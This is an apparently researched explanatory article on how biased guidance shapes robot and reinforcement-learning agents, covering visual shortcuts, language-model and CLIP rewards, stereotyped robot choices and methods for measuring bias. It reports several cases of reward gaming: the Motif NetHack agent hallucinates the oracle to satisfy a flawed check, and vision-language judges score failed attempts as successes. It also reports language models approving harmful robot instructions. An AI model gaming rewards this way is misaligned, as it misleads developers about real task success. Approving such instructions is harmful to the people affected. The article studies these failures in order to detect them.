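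The backbone is only part of the explanation. In a second simulator, where the background colour predicted the task, SmolVLA again had a shortcut rate of 0%. Keeping its backbone but resetting the component that produces movements raised the rate to 100%. That component had already been trained on other robot data. Even when it avoided the shortcut, SmolVLA often failed the task, and it succeeded only 10% of the time with the camera angles swapped.

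To find where the shortcut arose, the researchers blocked the flow of image or language information at one layer at a time. In the three policies they examined, image information pushed the planned action towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely corrected this in later layers. In the policies that relied on the shortcut, the instruction's effect in later layers was weak or in the wrong direction.

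### Three repairs for visual shortcuts

Gerigk and colleagues propose a method called task scrubbing. During training, an extra network predicts the task from the image information alone. The visual part of the policy learns to make those predictions fail, while the policy as a whole still learns to reproduce the demonstrations. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the image. The table gives results before and after scrubbing in the camera-angle experiment.

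| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, angles swapped | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The averages for π0.5 combine two different outcomes: scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in the third. On a real robot, where both cup colour and background predicted the task, one version of SmolVLA went from 0% to 100% success when the researchers broke the link.

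These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the scrubbing strength partly by how well it worked on swapped combinations. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't do that. The method also needs a label for each task, and every experiment involved only two tasks.

In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) limit what the policy can take from the image. They first train the movement-producing component without images, giving it the instruction, the arm's current position and the position the arm should reach next. They then let image information reach this component only through a narrow channel, which is also trained to predict that next position. This favours information about where things are over the colour of the table.

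The method raised success rates for four robot models by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus, which changes cameras, lighting and other conditions. The narrow channel seems to matter, because when one model's movement component could also use the image information directly, success under these changes fell from 71.9% to 67.7%, while success in familiar scenes stayed about the same.

The results on a real robot are less convincing than they look from the overall success rates. Over three tasks, success rose from 53% to 70% under new lighting, from 30% to 47% with a changed camera set-up and from 50% to 63% with extra objects. But each condition had only ten attempts per task, and each time a single task improved while the other two together got worse. With extra objects, for example, successes at moving an egg to a bowl rose from two to nine, while the other two tasks together had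 three fewer successes.

People can also mark which parts of the image matter. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network on human annotations to highlight the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction. While fine-tuning a policy, they penalised it for attending to other areas. They tested the method on π0.5 in five real tasks, with 30 attempts per task and condition. Average success rose from 27% to 53% in scenes with distractions, such as spare furniture parts or an open cupboard door, and from 60% to 69% in familiar scenes.

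They also report that the policy's attention matched human annotations far better after this training. This is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because they trained the attention directly. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised π0 for attending to images, it still took the shortcut in 68% of trials. The higher success rates are better evidence. But the method reintroduces human bias, because if an annotator overlooks a relevant object, the policy learns to ignore it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the cost of the annotations.

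### A language model that suggests goals

Exploration is a natural job for a language model, because an agent that tries things at random wastes most of its time. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, built a system called ELLM, which works as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's situation in words.
2. A language model suggests what to do next.
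3. The program describes what the agent then does, and a second language model measures how similar this is to the suggestions.
4. If the similarity is high enough, the agent gets a reward. Each goal earns a reward only once per episode.

The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The agent received no reward from the game itself, but it unlocked about six achievements per episode, while agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three. An agent rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine. The researchers had added many pointless actions to the game, such as trying to eat a zombie, so an agent could use common sense to rule out many of its options.

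The language model's common sense failed on rules specific to the game. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, but the model's suggested goals never included making one. The agent therefore got no reward for making a pickaxe, and no encouragement towards anything that requires stone. Longer training doesn't correct such an omission, because the same goal remains missing from the model's suggestions.

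The game filtered out some bad suggestions. Goals that didn't fit the agent's situation made up 13.6% of suggestions but only 1.1% of rewarded goals, since the agent usually couldn't carry them out. Goals that made no sense but were possible could still earn a reward, and their share rose from 16.4% of suggestions to 32.4% of rewarded goals.

Du and colleagues also used a simulated household robot that had to put misplaced objects where they belonged. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. In four rooms, it recognised 86%, 88%, 50% and 67% of the correct places, and the robot did much better in the first two rooms. But the correct places came from a survey of what people consider sensible, and some of the model's supposed errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. A model that is biased relative to the survey may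 therefore still match a particular household's preferences.

The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for novelty, or telling the language model what the agent has already achieved. The novelty reward could lead the agent to make a pickaxe even if the model never proposes that goal, but it would also bring back some of the pointless exploration that ELLM avoids.

### Similarity as a measure of success

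Models such as CLIP can also act as judges. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image. A developer can use this similarity as a reward:

reward = (image vector · sentence vector) / (length of image vector × length of sentence vector)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives a reward for any goal someone can put into words, without training a new reward model.

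A picture can resemble a description that isn't true of it. Suppose the goal is "a plate in the dishwasher". A picture of the finished task scores 0.30, a plate held in front of the open dishwasher scores 0.28, and a plate on the table scores 0.20. If the robot receives this score as a reward at every step and the episode ends on success, it gets the most reward by holding the plate in front of the dishwasher for as long as possible. If it gets a reward only for scores above 0.25, the held plate counts as success along with the finished task. A threshold of 0.29 would separate the two, but a change in lighting could easily shift the scores by more than 0.01.

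ELLM compares one description with another rather than comparing images with text, so a person or program must supply the descriptions. When a trained captioning network replaced the game's exact descriptions, the system often rewarded goals that the agent had not achieved. The agent unlocked fewer achievements, though it still did fairly well.

Larger vision-language models can watch a whole attempt and score it, but they make similar errors. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot five out of five for pulling out a drawer when the robot had slumped beside the handle and the drawer was still closed. On the study's benchmark, GPT-5's scores were off by an average of 0.81 points, the smaller GPT-5 mini's by 0.69, and those of a model the researchers had trained specially for the job by 0.67. While successes are still rare, even a few failures scored as successes can make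 up most of the rewarded attempts.

*VLAW*'s judge model also sees only 16 images from each attempt, so it may miss a brief collision that happens between two images. The finding that a stricter threshold reduced false successes rests on just 40 hand-labelled attempts.

### Finding the oracle without looking for it

A module's judgements can be sensible and still lead to trouble when a developer combines them with another reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The game shows short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers asked the language model Llama 2 which of two messages was the better sign, trained a reward model on its choices, and gave the agent

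total reward = a × reward from the language model's preferences + b × reward from the game

where a and b set the weight of each part. A message earned less each time it reappeared in an episode, which made it less profitable to repeat the same event.

The agent trained only on the language model's reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained directly on the score. It killed more monsters and lived longer, because the language model favoured messages associated with survival and exploration. An agent trained on both rewards scored higher still.

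In another task, the game gave 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent trained on the game's reward alone made no progress. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed close to another monster without attacking it. The hallucination made monsters appear as random other characters, and if one appeared as the oracle, the game counted the task as done.

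The agent exploited a flaw in the game's reward, which checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle. The language model's reward had taught the agent to survive long enough to find that flaw. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to unwanted behaviour together. A developer who tests each reward separately will miss the problem.

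The researchers then reworded their request to the language model without changing its meaning much. The agent trained with the new wording went down through the dungeon to find the real oracle. When they trained agents for the game score instead, the same rewording made no significant difference. So a prompt that looks harmless in one task can affect which strategy an agent learns in another.

### Robots that act on stereotypes

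A module trained on internet data can also make a robot act on social stereotypes. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published method that uses CLIP to choose which objects a robot arm should move. In simulation, they gave the robot blocks with photographs of faces that varied by race and gender, and used commands containing terms linked to common stereotypes.

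In one trial, the command was "pack the criminal block in the brown box". The robot first packed a block showing a Black man, then one showing a white man. Nothing in either photograph indicated a criminal, so neither block was correct. Over many trials, the robot's choices followed racial and gender stereotypes. It chose women as "doctors" significantly less often than men, and it identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races.

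Small differences in CLIP's scores are enough to cause this. If a photograph of a man matches the word "doctor" with a score of 0.26 and one of a woman with 0.25, a robot that always picks the best match will pick the man every time these two blocks are on the table. The method also had no way to reject all the blocks, so it had to choose one.

Equal treatment might mean picking men and women equally often for a word like "doctor", but a robot that picked every group equally often for "criminal" would still be judging people by their faces. Hundt and colleagues therefore argue that correcting the differences between groups isn't enough, and suggest that the robot should stop and refuse such a command. On their measure, a switched-off robot did better than the one they tested because it never acted on a stereotype. That is a fair point about these commands, but a useful robot also has to carry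 out harmless ones.

The words used to describe a person can bias a language model that plans a robot's actions. In one common method, the model estimates how likely each action on a list is to help with the task. If a word such as "mute" lowers the estimate for approaching the person, the robot may stay away, even though its movement skills work properly.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested several leading language models on robot tasks, such as deciding how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. The tasks used descriptions of people that varied in characteristics such as race, religion, nationality and disability. Among other results, models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" and "able-bodied" people.

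The researchers also tested whether the models would approve harmful instructions written in ordinary language. All the models failed this safety test, and the instructions they approved included taking away people's mobility aids. This fault differs from discrimination, since a model could treat every group alike and still approve taking anyone's wheelchair. Azeem and colleagues examined only the models' answers, without having a robot carry out the instructions. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current ones would fail.

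More recent audits suggest that the problem persists. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) found that vision-language models systematically link healthcare jobs with stereotypes of age, gender and race. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a language model can express little bias when asked directly but still show it in the actions it chooses as an agent. A model's answers to questions about fairness are therefore poor evidence of how a robot using it would behave.

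Neither audit tested a robot. The experiments above on π0.5, SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 used recent robot models but varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and objects, not people. Policies built on vision-language models could inherit those models' stereotypes, or fine-tuning on kitchen tasks could stop the stereotypes from affecting movement. Giving π0.5 the blocks with faces and the same commands would test this directly.

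## How can bias in guidance be detected and measured?

Every test for bias in guidance needs a reference that doesn't come from the guidance itself. For example, researchers can give a robot the same command with different faces on the blocks, knowing that the right response doesn't depend on the face. Metz and colleagues recommend repeating questions to estimate how much people's answers vary, but this isn't enough to detect a consistent bias, which doesn't show up as variation.

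### Simulated teachers with planted errors

The simplest reference is a reward function that the researcher has written. A program can then act as the teacher by adding up the true reward in two clips and choosing the clip with the higher total. The learner sees only the choices. Afterwards the researcher uses the true reward to score the trained agent:

normalised return = return after learning from choices ÷ return after learning from the true reward

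Because the program errs only when told to, the researcher can plant a single error and measure its cost. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around five imperfect teachers:

- The random teacher chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so it often picks the worse of two similar clips.
- The myopic teacher cares most about the end of a clip. It multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step before the last, so a reward ten steps earlier counts for 35%.
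- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The skipping teacher doesn't answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The indifferent teacher declares a tie if the totals are close.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions led to better results than perfect answers, possibly because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the learner a difference that hardly exists.

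Most of these errors are noise, since the random and mistaken teachers are as likely to err in favour of one kind of behaviour as another. Only the myopic teacher clearly has a systematic bias, which favours clips that end well. To study raters who like graceful robot arms, a researcher would have to add a bonus for grace to the teacher's totals. Researchers can use simulated teachers to learn what a known bias would do to a learner, but not to find out which biases people have.

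Researchers still rely on these teachers. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 30 scripted users to test a method for serving many users with a few robot policies. To make the users more realistic, they added B-Pref's errors, which changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. But the program picked one of the five error types separately for each label. A scripted user could therefore be myopic, judging a clip by its ending, and then be careless about the next, while a person who judges clips by their endings probably does so consistently. Kim and colleagues plan to test the method with real people.

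### Comparing simulated teachers with people

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts, and none adequately reported its participants' gender, ethnicity and education. Muslimani and Taylor tested their own method with 16 people. On one task it worked about as well as with a simulated teacher. They found no significant differences between demographic groups, but with so few people they could easily have missed a large one.

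In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made a more thorough comparison. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using either a perfect simulated teacher or the majority choice of 50 people per pair of clips. In total, 2,033 people took part. The table shows normalised returns after the first of ten rounds of feedback and over the long period of training after the tenth.

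| Task | People, after first round | Simulated, after first round | People, after last round | Simulated, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People taught better than the simulated teacher at first, when the figure moved almost at random. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people often declared a tie, while the simulated teacher never did. By the end, the simulated teacher was better on all three tasks, and much better at teaching the figure to stand. A researcher who used only the simulated teacher would have been too optimistic about the final result.

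The gap doesn't prove that people were biased, because a designer wrote the "true" reward and people may have had a different idea of good standing. The reward can also miss things that people would notice. Metcalf and colleagues saw that the figure people had taught to walk was running, with both feet sometimes off the ground, but its return of 0.80 doesn't reflect this.

The gap was smaller in a study of ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced a method that uses only the order of a person's ratings. It takes one run from each rating category, ranks the runs by predicted return, and adjusts the reward model until the ranking matches the person's. Eight people gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks. They chose their own scales, with between 4 and 12 categories, and used some categories only once. They often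 gave different ratings to runs with similar true returns. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

Kharyal and colleagues take the differing ratings as a sign that people value things the reward function leaves out. The differences could also come from noise or from a bias towards something irrelevant. Knowing the reward function lets researchers detect that people's ratings depart from it, but not explain why.

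Researchers can narrow down the cause of a bias by telling participants what each outcome is worth, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery-van experiment. If a participant understands the payoffs and still departs from them in a consistent direction, the cause is probably how she judges clips rather than what she values. But she may judge differently when the values are her own.

### Changing one thing at a time

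Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true reward for a chatbot's answer. But a researcher can create two answers that differ in a single feature and compare their scores. This is more reliable than comparing the scores of existing answers, because their features tend to occur together.

Suppose a reward model has scored 100 long answers and 100 short ones. Of the long answers, 80 are good, compared with 20 of the short ones, because people who know the subject wrote more. The model gives 2 points for a good answer, 0 for a bad one and an extra 0.5 for length. The averages are

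long answers: 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1

short answers: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

Long answers score 1.7 points higher than short ones, but 1.2 of those points come from quality. Padding a good short answer without changing its quality raises its score from 2 to 2.5, so length accounts for the other 0.5 points.

Comparing averages can even get the direction of the bias wrong. If the model took away 0.5 points for length, long answers would still average 1.1 and short ones 0.4. A developer who saw only these averages might penalise length further, when the model already penalises it too much.

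*RATE* (2024) compared the two approaches on several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than rewriting did. One model was designed to correct another's biases, including a bias towards length. By the rewriting measure, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also polish its style, and the reward model may respond to the polish. To account for this, *RATE* shortens a long answer, lengthens the result again, and compares the two rewritten versions, so both carry the same traces of rewriting. Padding can also make an answer worse, in which case a lower score would be justified. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the rewritten pairs too.

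To measure bias in a reward model, researchers can report how often it prefers the version with more of a feature, and how often it disagrees with the human majority. Both figures are necessary. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and the model prefers it only in the other 50. Both choose the longer answer half the time, but they disagree about every pair.

Developers should test the labels and the reward model separately, because the reward model may not have learned the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which raters favour agreement with the user on average, but the best-fitting reward model gives the agreeing answers a lower average score. This can happen when no set of scores reproduces all the raters' choices.

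The same method works for robots, except that the researcher changes the scene or the instruction and measures how the robot's actions change. Researchers have swapped camera angles, reworded commands and altered descriptions of people. They also have to know whether the action should change. It should if the instruction names a different object, but not if the instruction is only reworded.

The method finds only the effects of features that someone thought to change. Changing them one at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a robot may detect a black plate on a dark tablecloth or in dim light, but fail to detect it when both conditions are present.

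### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how well raters agree. Suppose each rater independently picks the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Now suppose each rater ignores accuracy and picks the longer answer 90% of the time. The calculation is the same, and so is the result. Kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is

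(0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64

for both groups of raters. Testing a reward model on choices held back from training has the same weakness, since a model that has learned to prefer length will predict the second group's choices very well.

In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, kappa was about 0.1 in the first round of feedback and 0.45 in the last, so people agreed most when the agents they had trained began to fall behind. The researchers also trained agents on 100 pairs from the first round, chosen in three ways.

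| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Raters agreed most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Raters agreed least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst normalised returns, so agreement gives some indication of noise. But choosing the pairs with the highest agreement was worse than choosing at random for standing and walking, and Metcalf and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two for running. People may agree most about easy pairs, from which the learner learns little.

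### Auditing the conditions of rating

If raters share a bias because they work under the same conditions, researchers may be able to detect it by comparing ratings made under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for one such bias. They suspect that raters under sustained strain, for instance after hours of reading about abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, with much less from people who compare chatbot answers.

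Suppose 20% of judgements come from raters under strain, who choose the more comforting of two otherwise equal answers 65% of the time instead of 50%. The overall share is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%

Adding more raters in the same proportions leaves the share of preferences for comforting answers at 53%. A reward model fitted to this share scores comforting answers 0.12 points higher. With τ = 0.1, training then multiplies their odds by exp(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3.

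A shift from 50% to 53% is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher needs about 4,400 independent judgements in each of two groups. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same material may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in teams of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters if the correlation between teammates' judgements is 0.1. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work.

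An auditor with access to the raters' records would check whether a rater's choices drift during a session or change as the rater sees more distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at the same moment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis loses support if the drift disappears after accounting for topic, model version and rating instructions. An auditor would also find no drift if every rater worked under the same strain the whole time, because there would be no ratings made under a different level of strain to compare.

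Companies rarely release such records, so the audit also has a version that needs only the finished model:

1. The auditor assembles 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness and neutral topics, and 50 where it is unclear whether the model should offer support or refuse for safety reasons.
2. The model answers each prompt at least five times, once with a standard system prompt and again without one.
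3. Software measures features of the answers, such as how early they validate the user's feelings and how much validation they contain compared with practical suggestions.
4. The auditor compares models and types of prompt. General training for warmth should affect all types about equally, while the hypothesis predicts a rise mainly on the distressing ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have designed a pilot study but report no results from it. The pilot would compare three successive training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B and drop any feature that software can't measure reliably. Even a clear result would provide little evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o supplied ratings for this model's preference training. The pilot can show whether the audit detects a change in emotional style, but not what caused the change.

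Researchers can get closer to the cause of a bias by assigning people to different conditions and showing every group the same behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues used simple interventions to change what raters believed about an agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed too. MacGlashan and colleagues had people watch a virtual dog behave well or badly, then compared how they scored an identical step. A difference between groups shows that the condition affects people's judgments, but researchers still need to know the intended task to decide which group judged correctly. A similar experiment on stress is possible, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that it could retraumatise participants and would need ethical review.

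### How far apart are two reward functions?

Researchers can also compare a learned reward function with the true one directly, but they can't just subtract one from the other, because the two may be on different scales. In B-Pref, for example, the scales differed simply because Lee and colleagues had limited the network's output. Here are three reward functions for a robot with one plate, where loading the plate ends the task and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

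| Action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the plate up | 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Load it into the dishwasher | 10 | 16 | 8 |

Reward function A rewards only loading the plate. B adds a potential-based bonus to A and then doubles everything, which leaves the best policy the same. C uses the same bonus without the doubling, but its designer forgot the deduction for putting the plate back. Under C, picking the plate up and loading it returns 1.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.0, while picking it up and putting it back forever returns 1.8 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5, so the robot never loads it. Yet C's rewards are numerically closer to A's than B's are, with an average difference of 1.3 compared with 4.5.

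Two methods remove the irrelevant differences before measuring the distance: EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, and STARC, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. One version of STARC replaces each reward with the action's advantage under a fixed reference policy. Suppose that under this policy, a robot holding a plate tosses a coin to decide whether to load it or put it back. The advantages are then

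| Action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it back on the table | −1.60 | −3.19 | +0.08 |
| Load it into the dishwasher | +1.60 | +3.19 | −0.08 |

Picking up the plate has an advantage of 0 in every case, because it's the robot's only option when the plate is on the table. The method then divides each column by its overall size. This makes A and B identical and C their exact opposite, at the maximum possible distance from them.

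EPIC removes the bonuses by averaging rewards over a fixed mix of states and actions. It then computes the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted reward functions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. It can be computed without knowing how the robot's actions change its surroundings. But its averages can include impossible steps, such as a plate jumping from the table into the dishwasher, and a learned reward model may give these arbitrary values. STARC takes into account what can actually happen, so it requires knowing the effects of the robot's actions. The STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on how much an agent can lose, in the worst case, by optimising one reward function instead of the other.

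A simpler option is to check whether two reward functions rank the same runs in the same order. Kharyal and colleagues did this to compare their learned rewards with the true ones. The result depends on which runs the researcher includes. Under reward function C, picking the plate up and putting it back earns more than loading it only if the robot does it at least 15 times. If all the runs were shorter than that, both A and C would rank loading first, and the researcher would miss the flaw.

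Ignoring scale can be a mistake in RLHF, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. In the earlier example, 60% of answers opened with a compliment after training. Doubling the scores would raise that share to over 99%, but both methods put the distance between the original and doubled reward models at zero.

These measures also depend on the reference. If a developer trains two reward models on choices made by the same biased raters, the distance between the models may be close to zero even though both are far from what the developer intended.

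### Describing a preference dataset in words

Tests that change one feature require somebody to suspect that feature first. Some methods instead search the data for candidate features. In 2024, Findeis and colleagues introduced Inverse Constitutional AI, which tries to summarise a preference dataset as a short list of rules. A language model proposes rules that could explain the choices between pairs of answers, such as "choose the answer that admits uncertainty". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each remaining rule predicts the raters' choices. It then checks whether a language model that follows the best rules can reproduce the original choices.

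In 2025, Movva and colleagues instead trained a network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and had a language model describe them. They found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while raters in two other datasets did not. Users of a public site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, even of harmful requests. A developer who pools such datasets would unknowingly combine opposite preferences.

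The descriptions suggest which biases to investigate, but they are weak evidence of what caused the raters' choices. In the example of long and short answers, "choose the longer answer" would predict many choices even if raters cared only about quality. A developer can test a description by rewriting answers to change only the feature it describes. The language model may also miss a preference that is hard to put into words.

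### Training with and without the guidance

A bias measured in the guidance may not affect the agent much. The most direct test is an ablation, in which the researcher trains the agent with and without the guidance and compares the results. It works best if the researcher also tests both agents in a changed environment. For example, a researcher could train one robot to load a dishwasher from a reward alone and another from the same reward plus demonstrations, then move the dishwasher and test both again.

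| Training | Success, usual kitchen | Success, dishwasher moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70% | 60% |
| Reward and demonstrations | 90% | 30% |

The demonstrations add 20 percentage points in the usual kitchen but subtract 30 when the dishwasher moves. A test in the usual kitchen alone would have shown only the gain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap in B-Pref, which doesn't test whether learned rewards still work in new environments.

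Removing the demonstrations also removes data, so the comparison doesn't show what was wrong with them. To find out, the researcher can replace them with the same number of demonstrations in which the dishwasher stands in different places. If the robot now succeeds when the dishwasher is moved, the fixed position was the problem.

The number of training runs needed to test for bias rises quickly when an agent learns from several kinds of guidance. Three kinds can be present or absent in eight combinations, so training five times on each combination takes 40 runs. Testing each kind alone takes fewer runs but can miss problems that arise only in combination, as in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o and the NetHack agent that learned to hallucinate the oracle. Repeating runs also matters because the same method can succeed in one run and fail in the next, as task scrubbing did with π0.5.

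### Which test suits which guidance

The table gives one suitable test for each kind of guidance.

| Guidance | Test | Reference it needs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and punishment | Show the same behaviour to teachers who believe different things about the learner | Identical behaviour in every group | Biases that all groups share |
| Preference comparisons | Collect choices in a task with stated payoffs | The payoffs, and a check that people understood them | How people judge by their own values |
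| Reward models | Rewrite one feature of an answer | Human judgements of the rewritten pairs | Features nobody thought to change, and biases of the human judges |
| Hand-written rewards | Compare the ranking of different runs with a person's ranking | A ranking the person has thought about carefully | Behaviour missing from the runs, such as a long loop |
| Sets of goals | Ask for results from outside the set | A list of wanted results from the agent's users | Results the users forgot to mention |
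| Demonstrations | Change a cue, such as the camera angle, but keep the task | The correct action in the changed scene | Cues that stayed the same |
| Success labels | Check attempts by hand, including near misses | The simulator's record or a close inspection | Tricks the policy has not found yet |
| Pretrained modules | Swap the module and test in changed surroundings | The same policy trained with a different module | Errors that both modules share |

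## Can a learner infer its teacher's bias and correct for it?

If a robot knew that its owner scores graceful runs 3 points too high, it could subtract the 3 points and would need no new ratings. In practice, the robot has to infer both what she wants and how her behaviour departs from it, usually from the same observations.

### From behaviour to values

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of it. The inferred reward doesn't have to match the person's real aims if a developer only wants to copy her skill and the copy works, but it does have to match them if the developer wants to know what she values.

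Both uses require a model of how people turn values into actions. The three most common models assume that a person always takes the best action, that she takes better actions more often (the Boltzmann formula), or that she maximises reward while keeping her choices as random as possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a correct model, behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential-based bonus. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the model is correct.

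### Many explanations for one routine

A deeper ambiguity arises when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is. Suppose a robot's owner puts the plates in the dishwasher every evening and leaves the wine glasses on the table. She may want the glasses there. She may also want them put away but forget them when she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching can settle such questions without further assumptions. Their argument has five steps:

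1. A person's behaviour comes from a pair: a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which is her way of turning values into actions. The planner includes all her biases.
2. Observation reveals only the behaviour. Even a learner that could predict her every action in every situation would not see the pair behind it.
3. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For example, a planner that produces her routine whatever she values fits any reward at all.
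4. Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, here the one that the shortest computer program can describe. But some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself.
5. A sensible pair is more complicated, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong each one is.

Three absurd pairs illustrate the fourth step. In the first, the owner chooses perfectly, and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. In the second, she has the opposite values and always chooses what she values least. In the third, she values nothing and just follows her routine.

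The same reversal works for a sensible explanation. If a planner p and a reward R produce her behaviour, so does the pair that reverses both:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the third step. The fourth depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. They support the fifth only informally, citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include such details. The problem of opposite values remains even if the fifth step is wrong.

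People infer each other's values all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do so they must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions. Examining how a person decides might also help. In one of their examples, a poker player who calls a bet may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please her opponent by losing and think his cards are better. Her decision process could distinguish the two, since in one case she calculates the odds from the cards and in the other she judges her opponent's behaviour. But to use this with people, a researcher would have to know what the signals in their brains mean.

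### Learning a bias from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions that might let a learner separate a person's biases from what she wants. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal. Knowing what the person wants helps because the learner then has to infer only how she plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that researchers who know a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing can infer her beliefs from her choices.

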